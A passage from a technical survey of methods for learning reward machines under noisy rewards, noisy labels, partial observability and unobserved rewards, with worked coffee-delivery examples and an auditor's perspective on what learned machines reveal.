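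SRMI learned the optimal policy in both tasks. JIRP timed out in both, and in the mining task it tried to infer larger and larger machines. The replay method worked in the mining task, with 20 replays per counterexample, but converged more slowly than SRMI. In the farming task it got stuck even though it needed only five samples of each trajectory, because the crop changes at random and the agent rarely saw the same trajectory twice. Without noise, all three methods did equally well. Both tasks were small and used a correct noise bound, so they don't show what happens when the bound is wrong. The constraint implies that a bound that is too small would bring back the spurious states, and one that is too large would merge states that should be separate.

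### Machines with random transitions

In *Learning Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Stochastic Reward Processes* (2021), Velasquez, Beckus and colleagues put the randomness in the transitions instead. In a probabilistic reward machine, the current state and the label determine the reward, but the next state is random. Later papers usually cite the version of the paper that Taylor Dohmen and colleagues published in 2022.

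In one example, an agent must deliver coffee to an office, but the coffee machine malfunctions 10% of the time and produces weak coffee. When the agent gets coffee (event c), the reward machine moves to a "good coffee" state with probability 0.9 and to a "weak coffee" state with probability 0.1. Delivering the coffee then earns a reward of 1 from the first state and 0 from the second.

For a single delivery, a stochastic reward machine with three states describes the same task by giving a reward of 1 with probability 0.9. The two kinds of machine differ when one random event affects several rewards. Suppose the agent fills a pot and serves two offices from it. With the probabilistic machine, both deliveries succeed with probability 0.9 and both fail with probability 0.1. A stochastic reward machine with the same averages draws the two rewards independently, so exactly one delivery succeeds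 with probability 0.18. An agent that could fetch a new pot after a failed first delivery therefore needs to know more than the mean rewards.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines* (2024) describes deterministic transitions as a limitation of ordinary reward machines, since random transitions are much more common in practice. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) uses a definition that allows both transitions and rewards to be random.

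Random transitions can also make a machine much smaller. For example, a robot might take an order from a customer who wants one of n items, each with probability 1/n, but doesn't say which. The robot collects items and brings them to the office, where it earns 1 if the right one is among them. A probabilistic machine needs 2n + 2 states: one before the order, one after the delivery, and two for each item the customer might want, depending on whether the robot has it yet.

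A machine with deterministic transitions can't pick the item at random, so it has to give the correct chance of success for whatever the robot is carrying, which is k/n for k different items. It needs a separate state for every set of items because any two sets can lead to different chances of success. If the sets differ in size, the chances differ for an immediate delivery. If they are the same size, the robot can first pick up an item that only one of them contains, which raises the chance only for the other set. There are 2^n sets, so the machine needs 2^n + 2 states, which for ten items is 1,026 instead of 22.

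Sometimes no finite deterministic machine is enough. If every bump into a wall spills the coffee with probability 0.1, the expected reward for a delivery after k bumps is 0.9^k, so a deterministic machine would need a separate state for every k. A probabilistic machine needs only three states for this task.

To learn such machines, Velasquez and colleagues adapt L*. Each cell of the observation table now counts how often each reward followed a label sequence. Two cells count as different if the relative frequency of some reward differs by more than

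√(½ ln(2/α)) · (1/√N + 1/√N′),

where N and N′ are the numbers of samples in the two cells and α is 1/M³ for M samples in total. With 1,000 samples in total, 53 per cell are enough to distinguish a success rate of 90% from one of 0%. Distinguishing 90% from 80% takes about 6,100 per cell if the total is 20,000. The agent has to produce the right label sequence for every one of these samples.

The 2021 version's construction doesn't exploit the compactness of probabilistic machines. Each state of its hypothesis combines a table row with a reward, and the next row depends only on the labels. It would therefore need a row for every set of items in the ordering task, and would treat the two deliveries from one pot as independent.

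Velasquez and colleagues also build a reward machine from a fixed policy. They ran an optimal coffee-delivery agent for 10,000 episodes, and the resulting reward machine showed that delivering coffee doesn't always earn a reward. They suggest this might prompt an operator to investigate the coffee machine. The reward machine has no transitions for decorations because the agent never stepped on one.

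### Turning detector readings into examples

*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced Prob-IRM, a method for noisy detectors. The 2026 paper by Parac and colleagues extends it to neural-network policies and continuous environments.

Both papers start from the detector's error rates. Suppose the coffee detector is 99% accurate, both when the agent is at a coffee machine and when it isn't. The grid has 108 cells, two of which contain coffee machines. If the agent is equally likely to be in any cell, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a detection is correct:

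(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65.

More than a third of the detections are false, because a false alarm can occur in so many cells. For the office, which occupies a single cell, only 48% of detections are correct at the same accuracy.

A trace now contains a probability for every event at every step. The learner samples ordinary traces from it, ten per trace in the 2026 version. Suppose a successful coffee episode has a probability of 0.9 for c at one step and 0.9 for o at the last, and all other probabilities are negligible. On average, 81% of the samples contain c followed by o, 9% contain only c, 9% contain only o and 1% contain neither. The learner merges identical samples into one example, whose weight grows with the number of samples merged.

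The learner then passes the weighted examples to ILASP, a program that searches for logical rules to explain them. Here the rules describe the transitions of a reward machine. ILASP minimises the total length of the rules plus the weights of all examples that the machine gets wrong. In the coffee case, it can learn a machine that accepts c, o and ignore the 19% of samples that sensor errors distorted. A machine that accepted o alone as a success would be wrong about the episodes in which the agent visited the office without coffee and had to continue. With infinite weights, the method would again have to fit every example exactly.

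With finite weights, ILASP may ignore a rare event because it can't distinguish it from an error. Parac and colleagues illustrate this with a task where the agent succeeds by visiting either A or B. The examples have a total weight of 10, and each transition in the machine adds a penalty of 6. After one visit to each place, each example has a weight of 5, so ignoring B adds a smaller penalty than including a transition for it. As the agent continues to alternate, the learner switches between a machine that accepts only A and one that accepts only B, even though the detectors are perfect. They calculate that the number of traces needed for a switch grows exponentially in the long run, so endless switching is unlikely in practice. For an auditor, the more serious risk is that the final machine omits a rewarded route because the agent rarely took it.

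### Goal, dead-end and incomplete traces

Prob-IRM learns from the outcome of an episode rather than from individual rewards. It classifies traces using two signals, which indicate whether the episode is over and whether the agent has reached the goal. A goal trace comes from an episode that ended at the goal, a dead-end trace from one that ended without reaching it, and an incomplete trace from one that hasn't ended. The reward machine must end in its accepting state after a goal trace, in its rejecting state after a dead-end trace, and in neither after an incomplete trace. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (2022) used the same three classes for traces without noise.

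In the coffee task, these signals separate delivery from breakage, which share the state u2 in the original table. The 2024 paper gives a reward of 1 for goal traces and 0 for all others, so a total reward of 0 doesn't show whether the agent has broken a decoration or is still on its way. The 2026 paper gives −1 for dead ends, so its rewards alone distinguish all three classes.

Both papers assume that the signals are always correct, for example because a person watches and decides when the task is over. The learner can then rely on these signals even though the rest of its data is uncertain, but an auditor may not have such reliable signals. The method also takes the three reward values as given and learns only the structure of the machine, so it couldn't discover an unexpected bonus for picking up coffee.

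### Acting without knowing the machine state

An agent with noisy detectors can't be sure which state its reward machine is in. Prob-IRM therefore maintains a belief, a probability for each machine state, and updates it after every step:

b′(v) = sum of b(u) · P(ℓ) over all states u and labels ℓ with δ(u, ℓ) = v.

Here P(ℓ) is the probability of the label given the detector readings. In the example with 99% accurate detectors, the agent starts almost certain that it is in u0. After one coffee detection, the belief is 0.35 for u0 and 0.65 for u1. The policy receives this belief and the agent's position in the environment.

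The update treats every reading as independent evidence, which can make the agent overconfident. If the agent stays in place for two more steps and gets the same reading each time, its belief in u1 rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96, although it has learned nothing new about that spot. Parac and colleagues report that this had little effect in their experiments, but the errors they simulated were random. A detector that always reports an office in a cell without one would give the learner consistent evidence for an office that isn't there.

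The belief also determines when to learn a new machine. After each episode, the learner takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the belief assigned to the true outcome. In the 2026 version, it calls ILASP when the average exceeds 0.6, which means the typical probability has fallen below about 55%. It adopts the new machine only if it scores better than the current one.

### Where Prob-IRM works and where it fails

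The 2026 experiments used office grids with random layouts and a simulated pool where the agent touches moving coloured balls. The detectors were 100%, 90% or 80% accurate. In the main experiments, only the detector for the first required event was noisy, except in the coffee and mail task, where the detectors for both were noisy. Parac and colleagues compared Prob-IRM with agents that had a correct handwritten machine, an exact learner that ignores noise, and a recurrent neural network, which can remember earlier inputs.

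| Task | Prob-IRM | Exact learner with noise | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver coffee | Solved at every level | Much worse than without noise | Not solved reliably |
| Deliver coffee and mail | Solved at every level | Much worse than without noise | Not solved |
| Visit A, B, C, D in order | Solved at 100% and 90%, worse at 80% | Did not converge | Not solved |
| Touch red, green, blue in order | Solved at every level | Much worse than without noise | Much slower |
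| Touch red before green, and blue at any time | Solved at every level | Worse than without noise | Solved more slowly |
| Touch red, green, blue, cyan in order | Solved at every level | Failed even without noise | No progress |

Prob-IRM performed about as well as the handwritten machines in most of these tests, though it usually needed more training. The exact learner's failure on the last task is little evidence about the effect of noise. Parac and colleagues attribute the failure to their parallel training setup, which gave the learner so many examples at once that it timed out.

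With 80% accurate detectors, agents did well when they had to visit up to three places in order, worse with four, and very badly with five. If each required event has an 80% chance of correct detection, a successful episode has an error-free record with probability 0.8³ = 51% for three places and 33% for five. False alarms would lower these probabilities further. ILASP also became slow on longer tasks. For the four-place task at 80% accuracy, it took 27% of the total running time on average and 75% in the worst case, compared with less than 0.01% for the coffee task.

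Too much noise makes learning impractical. When Parać and colleagues made all three relevant detectors noisy in the 2024 coffee task, the method didn't finish within 24 hours if only 50% of detections were correct. They found that it worked reliably only down to about 75%. In 2026, they replaced the simulated detectors with trained classifiers, which were good at recognising coffee (an average F1 score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect) but poor at recognising decorations (0.59). Both Prob-IRM and the handwritten machine then led to suboptimal policies.

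Auditors should be cautious about treating a learned machine's better performance as evidence that it describes the reward more accurately. In the 2026 coffee task with all three detectors noisy, the learned machine gave better results than the handwritten one. Repeated false readings gradually led agents with the handwritten machine to believe they had already delivered the coffee, which ended their episodes early. This false belief built up more slowly with the learned machine, which made it better suited to the noisy detectors.

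A simpler approach is to accept only events whose probability exceeds a threshold. In the 2024 experiments, this worked with a threshold of 0.7 when 80% of detections were correct. With a threshold of 0.9, the learner rejected every detection and learned nothing. Verginis and colleagues also use a threshold, but they improve the estimate of the detector during training and restart the learning when that estimate changes a lot. Their update relies on repeated visits to the same states, so it is difficult to use in continuous environments.

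### Choosing a method

An auditor can first test the detectors by placing the agent at a coffee machine many times and checking whether the label stays the same. If it does, the auditor can then repeat an episode with the same states and actions and compare the rewards.

| What the tests show | Method | What it assumes in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards vary, and the agent can repeat episodes | Average the repeats, then use an exact learner | Trajectories are repeatable, and different mean rewards are a known minimum distance apart |
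| Rewards vary within a known range, and repeats are rare | SRMI | The noise bound is correct, and no reward's noise hides a different mean |
| A few fixed rewards occur with different frequencies | L* with a statistical test | The agent can produce each label sequence often enough |
| Labels vary | Prob-IRM | The detector's error rates are known, its errors are independent, and the outcome of every episode is certain |

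Rewards of 0 and 1 usually require the statistical test because they easily violate SRMI's assumption. If the reward for one delivery helps predict the reward for the next after the same label sequence, the auditor needs either a machine with random transitions or an additional event that records the hidden cause, such as "coffee is weak".

None of these methods covers a task where both the labels and the rewards are noisy. SRMI assumes that labels are correct, and Prob-IRM assumes that outcomes are certain. The auditor could have a person correct the labels for a sample of episodes and run SRMI on those. The auditor could also use the corrections to measure the detector's error rates, which Prob-IRM needs for the remaining episodes.

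## When the environment hides part of its state

In the examples so far, the agent could see everything in its surroundings that affects the next step, and it needed memory only because the task depends on history. Many agents see less. For example, a robot might see only the room it is in. Researchers model this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives an observation o at each step instead of the state s, and several states can produce the same observation.

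### Two reasons to need memory

On the coffee grid, the agent has to remember whether it has fetched coffee because the reward for reaching the office depends on it. An agent may also need memory because the effect of an action depends on something it can't see. A second building has a hall, an office and a closet with a key card, and the agent sees only the room it is in. The action "down" takes it from the hall to the office if it has picked up the card (event k). Otherwise the door is locked and the agent stays in the hall. The reward for entering the office is 1 and doesn't depend on the card. The agent still has to remember whether it has the card, because the best move in the hall is "down" if it does and towards the closet if it doesn't.

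In a log from this building, going down from the hall earns 0 before k and 1 after it. A learner that predicts the reward from the current observation and action therefore needs two machine states. An auditor could easily mistake them for stages of the task, "first fetch the card, then go to the office", when they only record whether the door will open. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) describes the same confusion with a key and a locked room.

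Their machines assign the reward before the result of the action is known. The reward machines in the earlier sections read the label of the completed step, so a single state that gives reward 1 for event o would be enough here. But reading that label doesn't help if the hidden fact shows up only in the reward. Suppose the coffee machine has no power until the agent passes a wall switch (event w), the detector reports c whenever the agent visits the machine, and the agent can't see whether it got a cup. Then the sequence c, o yields rewards 0, 0, but w, c, o yields 0, 0, 1. The smallest reward machine has a state for "switch pressed", which looks like a stage of the task even though the designer only wanted coffee.

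Theorists have formal models for both kinds of memory. *Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* (2021) uses environments in which finite automata with outputs determine both the transitions and the rewards from the history. In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) measure how far back an agent has to look to predict the reward and to predict the next observation. They prove that some optimal policy needs no more memory than the longer of the two. It may need much less. If the environment replaces ordinary step-by-step rewards with their sum at the end, predicting that sum takes the whole history, but an optimal policy needs only the latest observation. Under their definition, the agent also has to predict the reward before the next observation arrives, so the locked door counts towards both lengths.

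In the reverse case, the reward needs no memory but the agent needs a lot. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, trained agents to find an invisible path, with a reward of 1 for success. Stepping off the path sends the agent back to the start, but the path stays the same, so the agent has to remember its earlier attempts. With a bonus for exploring, the best network with memory succeeded in 63% of test episodes and a network without memory in none. A reward machine that only recognises success would reproduce the rewards without recording anything about the path.

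### A machine that predicts observations

*Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2019) starts from this gap and introduces the LRM method. A longer study, *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021), was formally published in 2023.

"Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning" uses an example with three rooms connected by a hallway. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear at random in the green or the blue room, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for eating it. The agent sees only the room it is in. The smallest reward machine has one state and gives a reward of 1 for the event "ate a cookie". It predicts every reward correctly, but an agent in the hallway can't use it to decide where to go.

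Toro Icarte and colleagues look instead for what they call a perfect reward machine. With x as the current machine state, it satisfies

Pr(next observation, reward | whole history) = Pr(next observation, reward | o, x, a).

For the cookie task, this machine has four states: no cookie, a cookie in either the green or the blue room, a cookie in the green room, and a cookie in the blue room. They prove that a policy that is optimal given o and x is also optimal for the original task, and that a perfect machine exists whenever the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs. A belief gives the probability of each hidden state after a given history.

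The one-state machine already describes the reward completely. The larger machine's extra states record where the cookie is, and none of its four states is a stage of the task as the designer defined it. An auditor who read the larger diagram as a description of the reward might wrongly conclude that the designer treats the green and blue rooms differently.

### The objective and the search

Predicting full observations can be expensive, especially if they are images, so LRM predicts labels. For each machine state u and label ℓ, let N(u, ℓ) be the set of labels that came next anywhere in the log. LRM looks for the machine that minimises

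the sum of log |N(u, ℓ)| over all steps of all traces,

where u and ℓ are the machine state and label at each step. A low value means that few labels could come next.

Suppose the agent is in the hallway and about to enter a room. With the one-state machine, five labels can follow: orange room, green room with or without a cookie, and blue room with or without a cookie. The step adds log 5, or about 1.61, to the objective that LRM minimises. With the four-state machine, only three labels can follow if the cookie is known to be in the green room, because the agent will find a cookie there and none in the blue room. The step then adds log 3, or about 1.10. LRM also needs a limit on the number of states, because a large enough machine could memorise the recorded traces and bring the objective close to zero. The limit was ten in the training experiments.

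The search starts from a random machine and evaluates every machine that differs from it in one transition. It moves to the best of these and repeats until no change helps, then restarts from another random machine. The 2019 version used tabu search, which keeps a list of recently visited machines and doesn't return to them. The longer study compared both methods with two exact solvers, constraint programming and integer programming, on 120 problems, with ten minutes for each. Local search with restarts found or tied for the best solution on 85 problems, constraint programming on 60, integer programming on 38 and tabu search on 28. Constraint programming did best on small logs, but local search did better on large ones.

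The agent first acts at random for 200,000 steps to fill the log. It then trains with the best machine found, and searches again if a label appears that isn't in N(u, ℓ). Toro Icarte and colleagues tested LRM on the cookie task and two others. In one, a sign in the first room tells the agent which symbol to visit. In the other, the agent must find two keys and carry them one at a time to open two doors. LRM reached an optimal policy in the cookie task and came close in the sign task. In the key task, its results depended heavily on the algorithm that trained the policy. Four neural-network baselines, three of them with recurrent memory, made little progress on any of the tasks. The comparison favoured the baselines, because they also received the detector outputs and the plots show their best run but LRM's median over 30 runs.

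### What the objective leaves out

The LRM objective contains no rewards. After the search, the learner fills in the reward for each machine state and label by averaging the logged rewards. This works for the cookie task because what helps predict the labels is also what the agent needs to remember. In the original coffee task, however, the floor plan determines which events can come next, whether or not the agent has coffee. With enough data, a one-state machine scores as well on the objective as the correct three-state machine, so LRM does not favor the correct one. This may be partly why LRM failed on all five tasks in the AFRAI-RL experiments, which required the agent to visit places in a fixed order. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that the reward can be made part of the observation. Adding an event such as "earned 1" to the labels would make the objective favor machines that separate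 the coffee states.

The objective also depends only on which labels are possible, not how likely they are. In a counterexample from both papers, a hidden force usually pulls the agent down when it tries to move up towards a cookie. Pressing a button turns the force off, which makes the cookie much easier to reach but doesn't change which labels are possible. LRM may therefore miss the state that records whether the force is on.

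### Reward machines and transition machines

Wu and colleagues infer two small machines, one for rewards and one for observations, instead of a single machine for both. The reward machine gives the reward for its current state, the current observation and the action. The transition machine takes the same kinds of input and gives the next observation. Both machines change state only when they read a label. The agent tracks both states, and its policy depends on them and on the observation.

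Suppose the agent in the building with the key card gets a reward of 1 only for bringing coffee to the office, where the episode ends. A single machine that predicts the reward for going down from the hall needs four states to track whether the agent has neither item, only the card, only the coffee, or both. With two machines, the transition machine has two states for the card and the reward machine has two for the coffee.

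To learn both with one algorithm, Wu and colleagues define the Dual Behavior Mealy Machine (DBMM). It has two kinds of input. An observation paired with an action produces an output but leaves the state unchanged, while a label changes the state but produces no output. If the outputs are observations, the DBMM is a transition machine, and if they are rewards, it is a reward machine. The learner proceeds in five steps:

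1. It copies each trace into two versions, one with the next observations as outputs and one with the rewards.
2. It removes observation-action pairs that always give the same output, and labels that are known never to change the state, such as "no event". It puts them back after learning.
3. It learns the transition machine with DB-RPNI, a version of RPNI that compares two states by their outputs for the observation-action pairs recorded in both.
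4. It runs the transition machine along each trace and adds its state to every observation.
5. It learns the reward machine from these extended observations, again with DB-RPNI.

The fourth step removes the false stage from the simple version of the task, in which any entry to the office earns 1. Before k, going down from the hall leads back to the hall in the log, and after k it leads to the office, so the transition machine has two states, q0 and q1. The reward log contains the same conflict, with 0 before k and 1 after it. Once the learner adds the states to the inputs, "hall with q0" earns 0 and "hall with q1" earns 1. Because these are different inputs, the conflict disappears and the reward machine needs only one state.

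### Assumptions and running times

The method assumes a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state, so it does not cover the cookie task, where the cookie appears at random and the agent's moves sometimes fail. Wu and colleagues suggest probabilistic automata as a future extension.

DB-RPNI provably returns the smallest correct machine if the log covers every state and transition and distinguishes the states from one another. To distinguish them, the log must show different outputs for the same observation-action pair for any two trace prefixes that lead to different states. A trace that ends soon after a change of state can easily violate this condition. Wu and colleagues point out that the algorithm often succeeds even when the log does not fully meet these requirements, since the log only has to prevent incorrect merges.

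The method was timed against the integer program of Hyde and Santos and a method by Abate and colleagues based on hidden Markov models. All three learned from traces of an agent acting at random on small grids.

| Grid | Task phases | Traces | Wu and colleagues | Hyde and Santos | Hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 3 | 275 | 1.3 s | 5.3 s | 104 s |
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 500 | 3.9 s | About 5,500 s | Over 6,000 s |
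| 5 × 5 | 5 | 6,000 | 56.1 s | Timed out | Timed out |

On the 4 × 4 grid, the new method was more than a thousand times faster than Hyde and Santos's program, but that program was designed to solve a harder problem, in which there is no labelling function. Wu and colleagues left LRM out of the comparison because its running time and quality depend on its settings, so the timings don't show whether an auditor should prefer LRM or the new method where both apply.

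A second experiment used a random 25 × 25 grid in which a seven-state transition machine determined which places the agent could enter and a three-state reward machine determined the rewards. With 1,000 traces, the full method found seven transition states and two reward states in about seven minutes. Without the fourth step, the reward machine grew to 218 states. With 10,000 traces, the reward machine had two states with that step and 15 without it. A reward machine that also tracks the transition machine's state could need up to 7 × 3 = 21 states, so 15 is plausible, but most of the 218 must come from wrong merges in the smaller log.

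Removing uninformative inputs also shortened learning. With 10,000 traces, learning took about 70 minutes with these inputs removed. It took about eight hours if the learner kept the constant observation-action pairs and 18 hours if it kept the labels that never change the state. A standard Q-learning agent that tracked both inferred machines then reached the optimal policy on this grid.

### What the separation gives an auditor

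The separation removes many states that an auditor might mistake for stages of the task. It doesn't guarantee that every remaining state belongs to the task, or that the reward machine contains the whole task.

In the wall-switch example, the power never changes what the agent sees, so the transition machine has no state for it and "switch pressed" stays in the reward machine. The formal model can't distinguish task progress from physical facts, because it treats both as parts of the hidden state. The method sorts memory by whether it helps predict observations or rewards, which doesn't quite match the division between environment and task.

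Task memory can also end up in the transition machine. Suppose the designer wants the card in the office, which has a back entrance from the yard that is always open. Entering from the yard earns 1 with the card and 0 without it. The transition machine already tracks the card because of the locked front door, so after the fourth step the reward machine needs only one state. Its diagram shows no memory, although the task depends on the card. Something similar may have happened on the 25 × 25 grid, where the learner found two reward states instead of three. Or the task may have ended in the third state, so that nothing in the log could distinguish it.

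An auditor should therefore read the reward table together with the transition states and look for steps with the same observation, action and next observation but different rewards. When the agent goes down from the hall, it reaches the office if it has the card and stays in the hall if it doesn't, so the door can explain the difference in reward. Entering from the yard leads to the office with or without the card, so the different rewards show that the reward depends on history or on something the agent can't see.

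The auditor needs data on the hidden part, such as the full simulator state or a sensor on the agent's tray, to decide between those two explanations. The "switch pressed" state belongs to the environment if the learner no longer needs it once the observations show whether the agent has a cup.

Sometimes the auditor can find out what the reward depends on only by changing the environment. If the locked door is the only way in, the auditor can't tell from the log whether the reward depends on the card, as with the coffee in the building with one door. The auditor can unlock the door, leave the reward code unchanged and send in an agent without the card. If the agent gets a reward of 1, the card was needed only for the door; if it gets 0, the task requires the card.

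*Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) presents an algorithm, PEC, that checks whether collecting more data with the same policy could distinguish two candidate models. PEC takes the models and the policy, runs the models in parallel, and searches for a reachable pair of states in which one of the policy's actions has different outcome probabilities. Outcomes can include rewards. If no such pair exists, the two models fit every log from that policy equally well, regardless of length. The search takes time proportional to the size of the combined model, and it agreed with a brute-force check on all 3,700 pairs of models in the paper's tests.

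They also show that visiting every state isn't enough. In their example, one model stores whether the first observation was "left" or "right", and the other doesn't. The difference shows only when the agent runs down a corridor. An agent that always waits visits both memory states of the first model, but the memory can never be detected from its log.

For the building with a back entrance, the auditor could compare a model in which any entry earns 1 with one that requires the card. If the logged agent never uses the back entrance, PEC reports that the log can't distinguish the two models. If the auditor then allows that action, the search returns the missing experiment, which is to enter from the yard without the card. If the building has only the locked door, PEC finds no missing experiment, because the two models agree under every policy. The fast version of PEC assumes that the same actions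 are available to the policy after every history, which is often false for a trained agent.

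## Inferring the machine from behaviour when rewards are not visible

Every method described so far needs the rewards, or at least the outcome of each episode. Sometimes an observer has neither. For example, a company may let outsiders watch its delivery robot without showing them the reward code, and a mouse in a maze has no reward code. The observer then has to infer a reward that would explain the agent's choices. Researchers call this problem inverse reinforcement learning, and most of their methods infer a Markovian reward.

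Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, infer a reward machine without observing rewards or machine states. Their learner receives a model of the environment, the label of every environment state, an upper bound on the number of machine states, and the agent's policy for all histories up to a certain length.

### What a change in behaviour proves

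The observer sees the environment state s and the label history, but not the machine state u. If the agent acts differently in the same cell after two histories, those histories must lead to different machine states, as the first section explained. On the coffee grid, this shows that the empty history ε and the history c lead to different machine states.

The converse is false. Suppose the designer of the coffee task adds a tip of 0.1 for every step after a delivery. The histories co (a delivery) and d (a breakage) now lead to different machine states, because every later step earns 0.1 after co and 0 after d. But the agent can no longer influence its reward after either history, so an optimal agent has no reason to act differently. An observer could tell the two histories apart after one more step with a log of rewards, but not from behaviour alone.

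We can therefore prove from behaviour that two histories lead to different machine states, but never that they lead to the same one. Shehab and colleagues call a pair of histories a negative example if there is some cell where the agent acts differently after one history than after the other.

### An agent that tries everything

An ordinary optimal coffee agent never steps on a decoration, so nobody would find out how it behaves afterwards. Shehab and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming an agent that also values randomness. It maximises the expected value of

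the sum over all steps t of γ^t · (r_t + λH_t),

where r_t is the reward, H_t is the entropy of the agent's action probabilities and λ is a positive weight. The entropy is −Σ π(a) log π(a), which is largest when all actions are equally likely. The best policy under this objective is unique and gives every action a positive probability. The agent therefore sometimes breaks a decoration, and the observer can see what it does next.

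The observer records this behaviour in a prefix tree policy, which lists the agent's action probabilities for each attainable label sequence and each cell the agent can occupy after that sequence.

These probabilities may differ very little. Under the entropy objective, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the action's long-term value. In their experiments, Shehab and colleagues set λ to 1 and γ to 0.9. With λ at 1, if one action is worth 0.1 more than another, the agent chooses it only about 1.1 times as often. Their learner can use such small differences because it receives the exact probabilities.

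### From choices to transitions

The method has two steps. The first finds the machine's transitions with a SAT solver, much like minimal inference from logged traces, but the formula contains no rewards. In the notation introduced for logged traces, D(p, ℓ, q) is true if label ℓ takes the machine from state p to state q, and X(w, q) is true if the machine is in state q after history w. The transitions determine X, and a solution must meet these conditions:

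1. For every state p and label ℓ, D(p, ℓ, q) is true for exactly one q.
2. For every negative example (w, w′) and every state q, X(w, q) and X(w′, q) are not both true.
3. If D(p, ℓ, q) is true, then D(q, ℓ, q) is true as well. This condition is optional and applies to tasks where repeating a label changes nothing.

The learner starts with one state and adds states until the solver finds a solution.

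The original coffee task is simple enough to solve by hand. After ε, the agent tends towards the coffee machine, and after c, it tends towards the office. After d, it has nothing left to earn, so it chooses all actions with equal probability. Any two of these histories form a negative example, so the machine needs at least three states. If it has exactly three, each of the histories ε, c and d leads to its own state. The behaviour after any other history differs from two of these three, so that history must lead to the same state as the third. For example, the agent acts at random after co, as it does after d, so co leads to u2. An observer can work out all nine transitions in the coffee table this way without seeing any rewards.

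The third condition makes many negative examples redundant, because histories that differ only in repeated labels lead to the same state. This condition reduced the number of negative examples from 168,341 to 7,264 in a task where the agent patrols four rooms, and the solving time from about 7 seconds to 0.8 seconds.

### From transitions to rewards

The second step looks for rewards that make the observed policy optimal in the product of the environment and the inferred machine. An optimal policy with the entropy bonus satisfies

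λ log π(a | s, u) = r(s, u, a) + γ · E[V(s′, u′)] − V(s, u)

for every action a in every product state (s, u). Here r(s, u, a) is the expected reward of the action, and V(s, u) is the expected return from the product state, including the entropy bonus. The observer knows the left side and the transition probabilities, and has to solve for r and V. The learner also requires that the reward depend only on the machine state and the label.

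This requirement leaves few unknowns. The coffee grid has 12 unknown rewards, one for each combination of three machine states and four labels (c, o, d and the empty label), and up to 324 unknown values of V. Its four actions give up to 1,296 equations. But the solution is still not unique, because of the reward shaping described in the first section. For any function Φ of the machine state, adding γΦ(u′) − Φ(u) to each reward and subtracting Φ(u) from each V(s, u) leaves all the equations true, so the observer can choose Φ(u0), Φ(u1) and Φ(u2) freely.

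This shaping preserves some comparisons between rewards. If two labels lead from the same machine state to the same next state, shaping changes both rewards by the same amount. In the coffee task, o and d both lead from u1 to u2, so delivering the coffee always earns 1 more than breaking a decoration while carrying coffee. An observer can't tell whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or 0.5 and −0.5. If the labels lead to different states, shaping can even change which reward is larger. At the start of an episode, c and d both earn 0 before shaping, but suitable values of Φ can make either earn more.

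The unit of reward is also uncertain. If the designer multiplies all rewards and λ by ten, the agent's policy stays the same, so the observer must know λ to tell whether the rewards for delivery and breakage differ by 1 or by 10.

### Policy-equivalent machines

Policy-equivalent machines, as defined in the first section, have optimal policies that look the same to the observer, which here means that they produce the same prefix tree policy. Two machines that give the same rewards for every label sequence are always policy-equivalent, but policy-equivalent machines can give different rewards, for example when one is a shaped version of the other.

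Policy-equivalent machines can even have different numbers of states. In the coffee task with tips, a tip of 0.1 on every step after a delivery has a total discounted value of 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 at the first tip. Setting Φ to 1 in the state after a delivery and 0 elsewhere removes the tips and raises the reward for the delivery from 1 to 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. No reward then follows either a delivery or a breakage, so the two final states merge. The new three-state machine produces the same behaviour as the original four-state one.

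Shehab and colleagues found such a case in a simulated world with three coloured blocks. The robot has to build stack a and then stack b without building a forbidden stack d. If it succeeds, it earns 1 on every later step, but if it builds d, it earns 0.2 once and then nothing. The true machine has four states. The solver found more than 1,000 four-state machines that fit the behaviour but only one three-state machine, not counting copies with the states renamed. An auditor who looked for the smallest machine would therefore see no difference between the states the robot reaches after success and after failure.

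Policy-equivalence also depends on the environment. In the building where every route to the office passes through the coffee location, an agent on the near side of that location acts the same whether or not it has coffee, since it will pick up a cup on the way, and it always has coffee by the time it reaches the far side. A machine that ignores coffee and rewards the first office visit is therefore policy-equivalent to the true machine in this building, but not on the ordinary coffee grid.

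### How much history is enough

A machine that fits all short histories may still fail on a longer one. The sufficient length that Shehab and colleagues prove, already mentioned for the coffee grid, is

|S| × u_max²

steps, where |S| is the number of environment states and u_max is the upper bound on the number of machine states.

The proof removes loops, like the 972-step argument for JIRP. Each step of a history has a triple made up of the environment state, the true machine's state and the candidate's state, and there are at most |S| × u_max² different triples. Suppose the candidate agrees with all negative examples up to this length but assigns two longer histories to the same state, even though the agent acts differently after them. A history over the limit visits some triple twice, so the steps between the two visits can be removed. Repeating this brings both histories within the limit.

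Shortening the two histories changes neither the final environment state nor the final states of the true machine, so the agent still acts differently after them. It also leaves the candidate's final states unchanged, so the candidate still assigns both histories to the same state. The candidate is therefore inconsistent with the short negative example that these histories form, which contradicts the assumption.

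In the experiments, much shorter histories were enough.

| Task | Environment states | Machine states | Guaranteed length | Length used | Machines found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol four rooms | 16 | 4 | 256 | 6 | The true one |
| Patrol four rooms with a hallway | 9 | 4 | 144 | 9 | The true one |
| Build stacks a, b, c in order | 60 | 3 | 540 | 9 | The true one |
| Build a, then b, and avoid d | 60 | 4 | 960 | 8 | More than 1,000 |

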